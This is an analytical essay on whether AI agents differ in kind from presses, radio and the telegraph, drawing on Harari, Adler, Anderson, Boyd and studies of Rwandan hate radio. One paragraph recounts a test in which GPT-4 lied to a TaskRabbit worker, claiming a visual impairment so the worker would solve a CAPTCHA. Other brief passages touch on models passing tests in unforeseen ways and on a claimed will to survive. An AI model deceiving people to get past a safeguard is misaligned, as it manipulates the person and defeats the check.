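# Whether AI agents differ in kind from earlier information technologies

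## The claim that AI is an agent and not a tool

Information technology is any technique for recording, copying, sending or processing information, including writing, the printing press, the radio and the computer. With most of these, people supplied the content and decided what to do with it. An author wrote the text, a printer agreed to set it, and a station manager chose when to broadcast it. An AI agent seems to work differently. A person gives it a goal, and the program produces the steps one after another, using other software, until it reports that the task is done. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of over 100 independent experts, lists ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code among the current examples. Writers on technology disagree about whether such programs differ in kind from earlier technologies or only extend what those technologies already did.

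The best-known case for a difference in kind comes from the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari. His history of information networks, *Nexus* (2024), calls AI the first technology that can make decisions and produce new ideas without a person. Bombs do not pick their victims, he writes, and gramophones could play music but not compose it. He sums up the difference as "AI isn't a tool – it's an agent." *Artificial Intelligence*, his essay for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, says that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but could not write a commentary on it, let alone a new holy book. At Davos in January 2026, he said that the owner of an ordinary knife decides whether to use it for salad or murder, while AI is like a knife that makes that decision itself (*An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, transcript published by Digital Watch, 2026).

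These examples combine two abilities, making content and selecting what happens. Harari claims both for AI. HotNews.ro's *Yuval Noah Harari* reported in October 2026 his view that a press neither writes books nor picks which ones to print, while AI can do either. But a system can have one ability without the other. A chatbot may write a great deal and select nothing beyond its own words. Facebook's recommender system, the software that picks which posts each user sees, wrote nothing, but according to a summary of *Nexus* by Founding Fuel, Harari also counts it as having decided by itself what to promote during the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. Most of the alarm in Harari's version comes from the ability to select, since a tool that could only compose music would not frighten anyone.

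In the Davos speech, Harari also distinguished AI from older non-human actors. Many countries treat corporations as legal persons, and New Zealand has done the same for rivers and India for certain gods. But when one corporation buys another, executives and shareholders make the decision. Harari argued that AI systems will soon be able to manage a bank account or file a lawsuit without people making the decisions for them.

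None of this requires AI to be conscious. Harari told the same audience that AIs have no body or mind, and that there is no evidence they can feel anything. Frank S. Robinson notes in his review of the book, *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* (2026), that Harari finds even the word "goal" awkward for a system without desires. Harari is less careful elsewhere in the speech, where he says that AI agents can acquire a will to survive. That claim is far stronger, and his main argument doesn't need it.

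### Three premises

The argument has three parts:

1. Earlier information technologies left the choice of content, audience and purpose to people.
2. Some AI systems now make such choices.
3. That is a difference in kind: these systems have a property that earlier technologies lacked, as opposed to more of a property that both share.

*AI futures* (2026), a blog post on Harari's book, gives the first premise in its usual short form, that printing and radio were passive tools in human hands. "Choice" in the second premise need only mean that several courses of action were open and the system's own processing determined which one it took, without a person telling it which one to take.

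Harari needs all three premises, and a critic can deny any one of them while granting the others. One critic might point to an older technology that already made some of the choices. Another might hold that the developer or the user made every choice that counts and the program only carried them out. A third could accept the history and the account of present systems but still see only a difference of degree, because people have always handed over some of their decisions and now hand over more. Historians can investigate the first objection by checking what presses and radio stations did, and engineers can investigate the second by observing what agents do, but observation alone cannot settle the third, which depends on what should count as a difference in kind.

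### How a language model works

Judging whether AI systems make choices requires some knowledge of how they work. Nearly all the agents in this debate contain a language model, a program that computes how probable each possible next word is in a given text. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words.) After "The meeting starts at", a model might give "two" a probability of 0.2 and "purple" almost none. Software selects one of the likely words, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps to produce a whole page.

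Those probabilities come from a trained neural network, not from a programmer writing them down. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a neural network as layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength called a weight. During pre-training, developers run the network over billions or trillions of examples, and whenever it predicts wrongly, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the prediction. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model continues text plausibly, but it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

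Developers therefore train it further. They can show it examples of good answers, and they can use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces complete outputs, a person or a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. Engineers call this numerical score a reward. It can come from people's preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a piece of code works.

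Automatic checks matter for Harari's claim because they reward an outcome without specifying how to reach it. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a programming task and three pass the test. Each pass earns a reward of 1 and each fail earns 0. Training raises the average reward over all possible attempts, weighted by how likely the model is to produce each one. Here that average is the chance of success, about 0.3 at the start. Training makes whatever steps the three successful attempts contained more likely next time. Unless the developers also score the method, the reward doesn't depend on it, so they may be surprised by how the model passes the test they chose.

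Some people dismiss AI as "glorified autocomplete". Harari replied at Davos that human thoughts also arrive as next words, and that people often cannot tell where their thoughts came from. He may or may not be right about human thought, but it hardly matters for the comparison with earlier technologies, because what an AI system can do depends on what other software does with the words it produces.

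### The agent loop

*AI Agent Systems* (2026) points out that most real tasks take more than one question and one answer, so developers run the model in a loop. The surrounding software, called scaffolding or a harness, treats some of the model's output as commands. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes this loop for robots and notes that coding agents use the same one. The harness gathers the context, which includes the instructions and a record of what has happened so far. From this text, the model produces a tool call, a line naming an action such as a search. The harness executes the action, adds the result to the record and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call or, in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), when a budget runs out.

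An AI office assistant might have tools to search the room calendar, make bookings and send messages. An employee types that she needs a room with a screen for six people on Thursday at two. The context contains her request and a description of the tools, and the model first outputs a calendar search. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the context, where Room 301 is listed as free. The model then outputs a call to book Room 301. The call fails because a colleague has taken the room in the meantime, and the harness adds the error message to the context just as it added the search result.

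The employee left no instruction for this case. The model could plausibly search another floor, search for a three o'clock slot, ask the employee, or message the colleague to ask them to move. Which it does depends on the weights and everything in the context. Suppose it searches the other floors, finds Room 412, which has eight seats and a screen, and books it. Its last output is a sentence telling the employee where to go, and because that output contains no tool call, the loop stops. The program has made four tool calls in response to one human decision.

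An ordinary booking program could also have handled a full room, but only if a programmer had foreseen the problem and written a rule for it. Nobody wrote such a rule for the agent. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) attributes this ability to ReAct, a method that alternates written reasoning, action and observation, so that after an error the next piece of reasoning can lead to a different action. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, defines agents as systems that act, observe the effect and use the feedback to adapt. In the booking example, the agent adapts only through its growing context, and its weights don't change. Harari's phrase that AI can "learn and change by itself" is true of such an agent only in this limited sense.

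People also made many of the decisions in advance. Whoever set up the assistant chose its three tools, and could have withheld the one that sends messages. The designers of the robot harness went further and did not let the model decide whether to check its own work. The loop also doesn't guarantee good results. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls it "easy to draw and hard to validate", since the model has to pick the right subgoal, fill in the tool call correctly, detect incomplete or hostile results, and stop for the right reason. Such failures count against an agent's usefulness more than against Harari's second premise, because an agent that books the wrong Thursday has still made a choice.

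Harari's own example, as Robinson retells it, is a test in which OpenAI asked its model GPT-4 to get past a CAPTCHA, an online puzzle meant to keep programs out. GPT-4 could not solve the puzzle, so it turned to TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do small jobs. The worker there asked whether he was dealing with a robot. GPT-4 said no and claimed to have a visual impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. In this account, the testers set the goal, but nobody told GPT-4 to lie. A single staged test, reported second-hand, is weak evidence for a claim about AI in general, but it clearly illustrates what the second premise asserts.

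A chatbot that answers once would have responded to the room request only with text, such as advice on searching the calendar or a note to the office manager. The employee would then try Room 301 herself, find it taken and come back with another question. The program would receive new information only through her, and she would decide what to do next. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) makes the same comparison with travel: generative AI can draw up an itinerary, while an agent also books it and makes sure that it does not clash with other schedules. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes the change as one "from predicting an answer to selecting an intervention".

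A chatbot and an agent may use the same model. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and connections to other applications. Whether a product works as a chatbot or as an agent therefore depends largely on the software around the model and on what the product's owner permits it to do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a spectrum from simple chains of prompts to fully autonomous systems.

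### Why the answer matters

People use the history of earlier media to reason about AI. In *Nexus*, Harari cites the futurologist Ray Kurzweil, who took the printing press as evidence that information technology by its nature advances literacy, health and democracy. Harari also cites an 1858 editorial declaring that old hostilities could not survive the telegraph. He is less optimistic about print, which he says spread stories of a satanic conspiracy across Europe and fueled the witch-hunts of roughly 1500 to 1700.

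If AI agents differ from the press and the radio only in degree, both the hopeful and the grim lessons of those media apply to AI agents, with some allowance for speed and scale. The remedies that societies developed for those media also apply, including libel law, which holds a publisher responsible for what it chose to print. Those who see large models as social technologies, which process information to coordinate many people as markets and bureaucracies do, would also draw on the history of institutions.

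Some lessons from earlier technologies would hold even if AI differs from them in kind. Cheap copying of false stories fuelled the witch-hunts, and AI makes false stories cheaper still to produce, whether a person or the AI does the choosing. The inferences at risk are those that assume a person makes the choice. Harari's everyday example, which HotNews.ro takes from an earlier interview, is a bank customer whose loan application fails and who finds that nobody can explain the algorithm's decision. In his military example, people still pull the trigger but AI increasingly selects the targets, as he told The Economist in an interview that Antena 3 summarised in *Autorul „Sapiens” crede că AI va primi controlul sistemului financiar mondial*. AI's role there is harder to see from outside, because investigators who asked only who fired would always find a person.

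## What would make a difference one of kind

Harari's third premise, that AI systems differ in kind from earlier technologies, depends on a distinction that people developed mostly while arguing about animals. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin granted that the gap between human and ape minds was immense. An ape might plan a raid on a garden or crack a nut with a stone, but it could not solve a mathematical problem or think of shaping the stone into a tool. Darwin still held that the difference was "certainly one of degree and not of kind", because memory, curiosity, imitation, reason and the other faculties people boast of also appear in other animals, sometimes only in rudimentary form. A difference can therefore be enormous and still be one of degree, so showing that an AI agent works thousands of times faster than a clerk does not establish that it is a new kind of thing.

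Darwin also suggested that a power animals seem to lack entirely, such as abstraction or self-consciousness, might be a by-product of other faculties that had advanced far enough, with the help of language. This still allows for a difference in kind, because a by-product can be wholly new even if its causes differ only in degree.

### Apparent, superficial and radical differences

The American philosopher Mortimer Adler took up Darwin's question in the 1960s, and a chapter reprinted as *Intellect* (2020) gives his definitions. Two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it, as one airport runway is longer than another. They differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, as a triangle has angles and a circle has none. One such property is enough. Finding more of them makes us surer of the difference but doesn't make it greater, and two things that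 differ in kind can still differ only in degree in many other respects. Listing everything an AI agent has in common with a printing press therefore doesn't count against Harari's claim.

In a 1966 lecture, *The continuity of nature, part 1*, Adler added a test: two things differ in kind only if there could be no intermediate between them. Nothing falls between having angles and having none, whereas there could always be a runway of a length between two others. Some differences look like differences in kind only because the intermediates are missing. If a few bands of a rainbow are blacked out, the remaining colours seem separate, though they belong to one continuous range of wavelengths. Adler called this an apparent difference in kind, and he read Darwin's account of species the same way, with two species looking distinct because the varieties that once connected them have died out. Comparing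 a radio from 1950 with a coding agent from 2026 leaves out the technologies in between, which could make a difference in degree look like one in kind.

In a superficial difference in kind, one thing really does have a property that the other lacks, but an underlying difference in degree explains why. Adler's example is water. People can walk on ice, swim in water and inhale steam, yet all three consist of the same molecules in slower or faster motion. The philosopher Judith Economos put the idea into logical symbols in *Identity and "The Difference"* (1968). In a simplified version, x has the property Q and y lacks it because some shared quantity P is above a critical value c in x and below it in y:

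P(y) < c < P(x), and this explains why Q(x) and not Q(y).

For water at ordinary pressure, P is temperature, c is 0 °C and Q is the ability to flow.

A radical difference in kind is one that no such threshold explains. Adler trusted no example from the physical world, because he expected somebody to find an underlying difference in degree in any case he named. His one candidate was human thought. He argued in *Man and machine, part 1* (1966) that humans differ from other animals only superficially if the brain fully explains thinking in concepts, but radically if such thinking requires something immaterial as well as the brain.

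Adler's 1967 lecture, reprinted as *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (2007), describes a test of whether matter can think, which he took from René Descartes and Alan Turing. Engineers would try to build a machine that converses so well in ordinary language that a questioner can only guess whether it is a person. Success would prove that matter can think, while repeated failure would only make the opposite more probable. Adler expected an answer within fifty to a hundred and fifty years. Fifty-nine years later, chatbots converse in ordinary English on almost any subject, which is at least close to passing his test.

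Computers are physical machines, and Harari's argument doesn't require them to contain anything immaterial, so the difference he claims would presumably be at most what Adler calls superficial. The word is unfortunate, because a superficial difference in kind is still real and can matter in practice, as the difference between ice and water does to someone crossing a frozen lake.

Economos thought Adler's definitions were too broad. Under them, a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one. Every object also has its own position in space and time, so everything would differ radically in kind from everything else. She thought restricting which properties count would probably avoid this result. The problem is worse for technologies, because it is easy to find new properties in them. A radio needs electricity and a press in 1500 did not, but we can't infer anything about propaganda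 or democracy from that. Anyone who says that AI differs in kind should explain why they based the claim on a particular property.

### When more becomes different

Thresholds like the melting point of ice occur well beyond Adler's example. The physicist P. W. Anderson made the best-known case for them in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that knowing those laws is enough to work out how large collections of particles behave. "At each level of complexity entirely new properties appear", he wrote, and understanding them takes research of its own. A retrospective, *Fifty years of 'More is different'* (2022), credits the essay with crystallising the idea of emergence.

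One of Anderson's examples is a series of molecules. In ammonia, a nitrogen atom sits on top of three hydrogen atoms like the tip of a pyramid. About 30 billion times a second, it slips through the triangle of hydrogens to the other side, turning the pyramid inside out. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and it flips at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and when Anderson wrote, nobody had seen it flip at a measurable rate, though in theory it eventually would. Sugar molecules have about forty atoms, and the ones made by living things all spiral in the same direction and never flip. The same laws apply to all these molecules, but the sugars permanently keep an orientation that ammonia loses in a fraction of a second.

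Nobody can identify the atom at which permanence began. Strictly speaking, Anderson's sharp transitions occur only in an idealised system with infinitely many particles, and real systems only approach them. The new behaviour is also hard to predict. Physicists had all the fundamental laws they needed to explain superconductivity thirty years before they explained it.

Anderson warned that there might be no useful parallel between physics and culture, so his molecules prove nothing about AI. They do show a gap in the common argument that nothing new appeared because AI agents grew out of older software by small steps. *More Is Different* closes with an exchange from Paris in the 1920s, in which Fitzgerald says the rich are different from us and Hemingway replies that yes, they have more money. Anderson thought this summed up his point, but Hemingway's reply would equally suit someone who sees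 only a difference of degree. Anyone who appeals to a threshold therefore has to say what the new property is and roughly where it starts.

Suppose an office supervisor needs thirty seconds to check one action by an AI agent and has eight hours a day for the job, so she can check 960 actions. She can check everything done by the booking assistant that made four tool calls to find a meeting room, or by a busier one that makes 900 a day. At 4,000 a day, checking everything would take her more than 33 hours, so most of the agent's actions go unseen. Only the number of actions has grown, but the office can no longer guarantee that a person looks at each one. Four more supervisors would restore that guarantee, so the threshold depends on how many people the office is willing to pay, unlike a physical threshold such as the melting point of ice.

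### Kinds without a defining property

Adler's definitions depend on a single property, but many of the groupings that scientists rely on have no single defining property. *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (Boyd, 1991) describes the traditional view that a fixed set of properties defines a natural kind and reliably occurs with many others. Gold fits this view because any atom with 79 protons is gold, and gold's colour, weight and softness accompany that property. Boyd argued that many other useful kinds are clusters of properties. *NK≠HPC*, by Magnus, quotes a popular summary by the philosopher Hilary Kornblith, in which a kind is a cluster of properties that "work to maintain and reinforce each other".

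Most dogs, for example, have four legs, fur and a bark, but none of these traits is required, and a silent dog with three legs is still a dog. Common descent and interbreeding keep most of the traits together in most dogs, so knowing that an animal is a dog lets someone predict a good deal about it.

Philosophers still disagree about what makes something a kind. Barberousse, Longy and colleagues (2020) describe accounts ranging from strict essences to explanatory or predictive usefulness. In *Scientific kinds*, Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014) call Boyd's theory the emerging received view but object that it neglects many kinds. Still, the basic observation about clusters is hard to dispute, and it affects how one should test Harari's claim.

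"AI agent" may well name a cluster of properties: an agent reacts to results, works towards an objective, picks its own steps and keeps going without supervision. These properties may never have occurred together before, so finding each one in a different older machine would not show that agents are nothing new. But a new combination does not by itself make a difference in kind, since a device that was the first to be blue, pocket-sized and able to play chess would also have one.

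Boyd argues that a cluster of properties has to be useful in explanation and prediction, and that causes in the world determine whether it is. An agent's properties do seem to support one another, whereas being blue does not help a machine play chess. A program that reads error messages can recover from a failed booking, so its owner can leave it alone for longer, and it then has more results to react to.

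### One kind for physics, two for law

Which properties count depends partly on what a classification is for. *Natural kinds in evolution and systematics* argues that in biology, the aims a grouping serves matter at least as much as the metaphysics behind it. Kinds still aren't arbitrary, because, as Boyd puts it, some classifications fit the demands "set by our projects and by nature itself" better than others.

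Suppose a worker at a banknote factory secretly prints an extra note with the official paper, ink and plates. It is physically indistinguishable from the note printed before it, but legally it is a forgery rather than money because nobody authorised it. Conversely, the law can count corporations as persons although they have almost nothing physically in common with human beings.

Lawmakers also turn differences of degree into differences of kind. Age is continuous, but a voting age of eighteen divides people into those who may vote and those who may not. Adler warned that if humans differed from animals only in degree, the distinction between persons and things would collapse, and a group that thought itself superior could treat other people as people now treat livestock. His argument assumes that a moral or legal line must correspond to a gap in nature. The voting age works without such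 a gap, although legislators can move it.

Classifying something can change it. Boyd was replying to the philosopher Ian Hacking, who had pointed out that people change their behaviour in response to how others classify them. Something similar can happen to software. A company that regards a program as an agent may give it passwords and a budget, which the company would never give a search engine, and these let the program do more of what agents do.

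A chatbot and an agent that run on the same model are the same kind of thing to an engineer interested in the model, but they may be different kinds to an employer deciding what to supervise, because only the agent can spend the company's money.

### Two earlier changes: print and the telegraph

A scribe had to repeat all the work for each copy of a book, while a printer could set the type once and print hundreds of copies from it. Copies became more numerous, faster to produce and cheaper, so most of what changed with print was a matter of degree. A large enough workshop of scribes could also produce many copies.

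The uniformity of printed copies is the better candidate for a difference in kind. Handwritten copies of a book rarely broke their pages at the same words, but copies from one printing nearly always did, so a scholar could send a reader in another city to a particular page. Uniformity is still a matter of degree, since a careful scribe could copy page for page and printers sometimes corrected the type halfway through a run. But a page reference is of little use until nearly all the copies agree. In Adler's terms this is a superficial difference in kind, because agreement between copies increased until it made a new practice possible.

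The telegraph looks like a clearer case. James Carey, an American scholar of communication, argued that it separated communication from transport. A letter could go no faster than the rider or ship carrying it. A faster horse shortened the delay, but the letter still travelled with the horse. A telegram about a cargo, however, could arrive long before the cargo. By Adler's definition, this makes the telegraph different in kind from the post.

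Earlier signalling systems, however, had already separated the message from the messenger. People had used beacon fires since antiquity, and in the 1790s France began building chains of towers that relayed messages by moving wooden arms. The electric telegraph had greater range and capacity than these systems, and it also worked in fog. It thus differed in kind from the post but, in the respect that interested Carey, mostly in degree from the signal tower.

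Anyone who claims that AI agents have a property that earlier technologies lacked should compare them with the closest earlier technology, rather than with the printing press, which is easy to distinguish from them. The telegraph makes Harari's claim less extravagant than it sounds. If the telegraph differed in kind from the post, AI would not be the first information technology to differ in kind from an important predecessor.

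### Three conditions for a real difference

The following three conditions are this report's own proposal. A property marks a real difference in kind between AI agents and an earlier information technology if:

1. the earlier technology lacked the property altogether, and did not merely have a weak form of it;
2. the people running the earlier technology did not already supply it;
3. it changes what we should predict or do.

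By Adler's definition, AI agents differ in kind from earlier information technologies only if they have a property that those technologies lack. That property can be a combination of parts that existed separately, as long as the parts reinforce one another as they do in Boyd's clusters.

The condition about people is there because no information technology ever worked alone. Old lifts had an operator who stopped the car level with the floor. Automatic lifts do this themselves, but passengers already got the same service from the older machine and its operator together. Likewise, people at a printing house chose the texts that its presses printed. If an AI system now makes that choice, the work has moved from a person to a program, but the printing house as a whole does nothing new.

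This condition is the most contestable. Harari could object that the move from person to program is what worries him, and that the condition rules out his claim in advance. It does make his case harder, but an AI system could still meet it by doing something that neither the equipment nor its staff had ever supplied, perhaps by working towards a result that nobody in the organisation wanted. Where a choice has merely moved from a person to a program, people may still need new rules, because they can question, dismiss or sue an employee but not a program. That need does not by itself show that the technology has a new property.

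The requirement that a difference have consequences deals with Economos's one-armed man. A difference counts only if someone who ignored it would make worse forecasts or decisions. The difference between the telegraph and the post meets all three conditions. Letters never travelled faster than their carriers, adding more riders could not have changed that, and a merchant who assumed that news of prices still travelled by ship would have lost money.

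### The candidate criteria

Arguments that AI agents are something new appeal to several different features. Six of them need testing against these conditions:

- Response to feedback: information about the effects of past behaviour alters later behaviour, as when the booking assistant searched other floors after an error message.
- Goal-directedness: the system's tendency to bring about some outcome explains much of what it does. Researchers have proposed formal measures of this.
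- Choice of targets and tactics: the system's own processing settles whom to address or attack, and by what means.
- Unattended work: the system takes many steps between one human decision and the next. The number of steps is a matter of degree, so a difference in kind here would have to come from a threshold.
- Ends of its own: the system pursues an outcome that neither its developer nor its user set.
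- Failure of existing rules: laws and habits that people developed for earlier technologies, such as a publisher's liability for libel, stop working.

The failure of existing rules is a consequence, not a property of a machine, so it cannot establish a difference in kind unless one of the other criteria is also met. Rules can also fail because of quantity alone. A court that can handle a thousand libel cases a year could not handle a million, even if a person had written every libel.

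## In what sense print and broadcasting were passive

Harari's first premise is that print and radio were passive media, in the sense that people, not the equipment, chose what to carry, to whom and when. The word "passive" often also means harmless, weak or neutral, but it doesn't here. Much of the argument over whether media are passive comes from confusing these meanings.

### A print shop and a radio station

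In a hand-press shop, a compositor picked metal letters out of a case one at a time, arranged them in lines and locked the finished pages into a frame. One pressman inked the type, and another laid a sheet of paper over it and pulled a bar to press them together. A good pair could print about 250 sheets an hour on one side, and every sheet repeated the compositor's letters, including his mistakes.

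Benjamin Franklin ran such a shop in Philadelphia, and his *Apology for Printers*, published in his newspaper in June 1731, explained how he decided what to print. He had printed a customer's handbill advertising a voyage to Barbados, with a note that the ship would take "No Sea Hens nor Black Gowns". The note offended clergymen, who were the "Black Gowns". Franklin replied that he had taken five shillings for the job without asking what the words meant. He argued that if printers published only what they approved of, people would have nothing to read but printers' opinions. He added that he refused work that could seriously injure someone, however much a customer pressed him.

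At least three people therefore had a say in the handbill. The customer wrote it, Franklin could have refused it, and whoever stuck the copies up around town largely decided who would see them. Franklin learned of the response from people who complained to him. He had to wait for an issue of a weekly paper to answer, and he could not ensure that his answer reached the people who had read the handbill.

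A radio transmitter is more complicated, but it has no more influence over the programme. It converts an electrical signal from the studio into radio waves, and it sends out the same waves whether or not anyone is listening. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), founded by Hutu hardliners, went on air in Rwanda in July 1993. It kept broadcasting during the genocide of 1994, in which Hutu extremists and the people they recruited killed at least 500,000 of the country's Tutsi minority. One of the founders, Ferdinand Nahimana, wrote editorials and gave journalists scripts to read, according to *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014). The station won its audience with popular music, gossip and phone-in shows. *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (Danning, 2018) recounts that once the killing had begun, presenters sometimes told listeners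 where to find particular people and read out the number plates of cars in which others were trying to escape.

People also decided when information went out. On the morning after the killing of Rwanda's president, which set off the genocide, RTLM reported the news while the state station, Radio Rwanda, apparently played only classical music. Both stations had working transmitters, but a power struggle had paralysed the staff of Radio Rwanda.

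Callers could tell RTLM's presenters what they thought, but the transmitter received no information about the audience. Other broadcasters often knew little about their listeners. The BBC set up a department to survey its audience only in 1936, fourteen years after its first broadcast. A presenter can correct a mistake in the next sentence, far sooner than Franklin could, but only if somebody points it out. A radio station can therefore react quickly through its staff, even though its equipment is passive.

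Nobody fully chose RTLM's audience. Its founders probably picked a mountain for their main transmitter to reach as many Hutu as possible, but hills blocked the signal to many villages. Franklin couldn't control who walked past a handbill either. The first premise is therefore too strong if it means that people fully determined who received a message. The argument needs only the weaker claim that the equipment did not choose the recipients. A hill blocks a signal regardless of what is being broadcast or who lives behind the hill.

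### What it means to call a press an agent

Several scholars have attacked the idea that media are passive. In *Understanding Media* (1964), the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan quoted David Sarnoff, head of the broadcasting company RCA, who had said that the products of science are neither good nor bad in themselves and that their value depends on how people use them. McLuhan called this "the voice of the current somnambulism", or sleepwalking. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein called her best-known book *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). Such writers could be claiming that a medium has effects of its own, that it makes some uses easier than others, or that it pursues an outcome. Only pursuing an outcome would make a press an agent in Harari's sense.

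McLuhan and Eisenstein mainly argued that media have effects. McLuhan's slogan, "the medium is the message", means that the most important thing about a medium is how it changes the scale, pace or pattern of people's lives, whatever they use it to send. His example was the railway, which produced new kinds of cities regardless of the freight it carried. Eisenstein showed how print let scholars lay many copies and editions side by side, so that an astronomer could compare rival tables without travelling between libraries. She deliberately called printing "an agent", not "the agent", of change. She used "agent" in much the same sense as a chemist who calls bleach a whitening agent, to mean something that produces an effect without having aims of its own.

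Another historian, Adrian Johns, objected in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that Eisenstein credited the press with something people had done. Early printed books were full of errors and often pirated, and readers came to trust them only after printers, booksellers and authors had worked for generations to make them trustworthy. If Johns is right, print was even more passive than Eisenstein thought. But even if Eisenstein is right that the press had large effects no printer planned, people could still have chosen every text.

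The claim that media favour some uses over others goes back to McLuhan's older colleague in Toronto, the economic historian Harold Innis. In *The Bias of Communication* (1951), Innis argued that heavy, durable materials such as stone and clay suit institutions that want to preserve their authority over centuries, like a priesthood. Papyrus and paper are light, and suit governments that have to send orders over long distances. A king with only stone tablets could have tried to run a distant province, but it would have been difficult. Innis's argument conflicts with the first premise only if leaving a choice to people means leaving them an unlimited one. RTLM's founders chose what their listeners would hear, even though they couldn't send one programme to Hutu listeners and another to Tutsi listeners in the same street.

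The American political theorist Langdon Winner went further in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). His most famous example is the low bridges over Long Island's parkways, some with only nine feet of clearance. In Winner's account, the official Robert Moses ordered low bridges to keep out buses, and so to keep out the poor and Black New Yorkers who depended on them to reach the beach. The sociologist Bernward Joerges replied in 1999 that the rules already barred buses from the parkways, so the bridges may have had no such purpose. But even Winner's version supports the first premise, because the purpose was Moses's even though the bridges went on excluding people after he died.

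Another of Winner's examples is a tomato harvester, developed by researchers at the University of California, that only large farms could afford. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, though Winner did not think anyone had plotted this. A technology can therefore benefit one group over another without anyone having chosen that result. But the harvester did not act to bring the result about, since it would have picked small farmers' tomatoes just as well if they had formed cooperatives and shared the machines.

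The French sociologist Bruno Latour seems to come closest to treating objects as agents. In one of his examples, a hotel manager tired of asking guests to leave their keys at the desk attaches a heavy weight to each key. Guests then return the keys because the weights are a nuisance in their pockets. In *Reassembling the Social* (2005), Latour counted as an actor anything that changes "a state of affairs by making a difference". This includes the weight, Franklin's press and the hills of Rwanda. Latour stated that an actor doesn't need intentions, so his definition doesn't contradict the first premise. The definition also can't help decide whether AI is new, because it counts both an AI agent and a hotel key as actors.

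Latour raises a harder problem in *Pandora's Hope* (1999), where he argues that a person holding a gun is a different actor from either the person or the gun alone, and that it is a mistake to ask which of the two did the shooting. A reader who agrees will find it artificial to separate what the press did from what the printer did, and will think the comparison should be between a printer with a press and a person with an AI agent.

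None of these five writers claimed that a press, a transmitter or a bridge pursues an outcome. They disagreed with Sarnoff about how much a medium matters, and they were probably right. Jeff Jarvis, a media theorist, takes a position close to Sarnoff's on AI. In an interview in the World Economic Forum's *The Gutenberg Parenthesis*, he said the danger lies not in the technology but in people, who "can be dangerous with it". That was true of presses because people decided what they printed, so it may not be true of a system that makes some choices itself.

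### Propaganda on Rwandan radio

Passive media can contribute to terrible harm, and researchers have tried to measure how much. Yanagizawa-Drott did this using the hills around RTLM's transmitters. Villages with good reception might have differed from villages without it in many other ways, so he compared villages within the same commune, a local district, and adjusted for their altitude and distance from the transmitter. Most of the remaining difference in reception depended on whether a hill happened to block the signal.

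He used software for predicting radio signals to estimate what share of each village could receive RTLM. As a measure of violence, he took the number of people whom local courts later prosecuted for crimes during the genocide: about 77,000 for organised violence, mostly in militias, and about 432,000 for violence as individuals. Problems with matching village names left 1,065 of the country's 1,513 villages. In simplified form, he estimated β in this equation:

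log(number prosecuted) = β × (share of the village with reception) + other factors

If β is above zero, villages with better reception had more participants, other things being equal. An increase of one standard deviation in reception, a typical difference between villages, was associated with 12 to 13 per cent more participants. Danning reports that reception covered 19 per cent of a village on average, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. A village with reception in 42 per cent of its area would have had roughly 112 people prosecuted for every 100 in an otherwise similar village with average reception.

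Yanagizawa-Drott also tested reception of another station, which had not called for killing, and found no effect on violence. What people said on air mattered, rather than radio reception itself. This shows how much can depend on content, though it doesn't refute McLuhan, who was writing about how a medium changes a society over decades.

Villages also had more militia violence when their neighbours could hear RTLM. This indirect effect accounted for about 16,000 participants in militia violence, compared with 6,000 from reception in the village itself. Altogether, Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 51,000 participants to the station, or roughly 10 per cent of the total.

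In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, a condensed version of a 2007 article, the political scientist Scott Straus argued against the much stronger claim that radio drove the genocide. Much of his evidence came from a 2002 survey of 210 convicted perpetrators, sampled at random in 15 prisons. Most said they joined after an official, a local notable or a group of violent men approached them in person. Of the 176 who answered a direct question about radio, 85 per cent said it had not led them to take part. Nobody named radio as their main reason. Straus acknowledged that perpetrators may lie or misremember.

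He also argued that the timing and the range were wrong. Most of the killing took place in April, while the most violent surviving broadcasts date from mid-May onwards. But only four of the 34 surviving transcripts definitely come from April, so it is hard to know what listeners heard then. Straus cited a technician's testimony that the transmitter on Mount Muhe was weaker than the 100-watt one in the capital, but the government agency that supplied Yanagizawa-Drott's data put the Mount Muhe transmitter at 1,000 watts. If the agency is right, Straus probably underestimated how far the station reached, although even the later data show poor reception in most villages.

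The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Straus thought radio's effect was "marginal but real", and if radio caused a tenth of all participation, most of the genocide had other causes. Yanagizawa-Drott's indirect effect also fits Straus's interviews if RTLM persuaded a few local leaders, who then recruited people face to face in nearby villages. Discussing an early draft of the radio study, Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011) noted that an estimate of the average effect cannot disprove Straus's main point that broadcasts mattered only in a setting that was already violent. Straus's conclusion had not changed when a book on media and atrocity reprinted his article as *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019).

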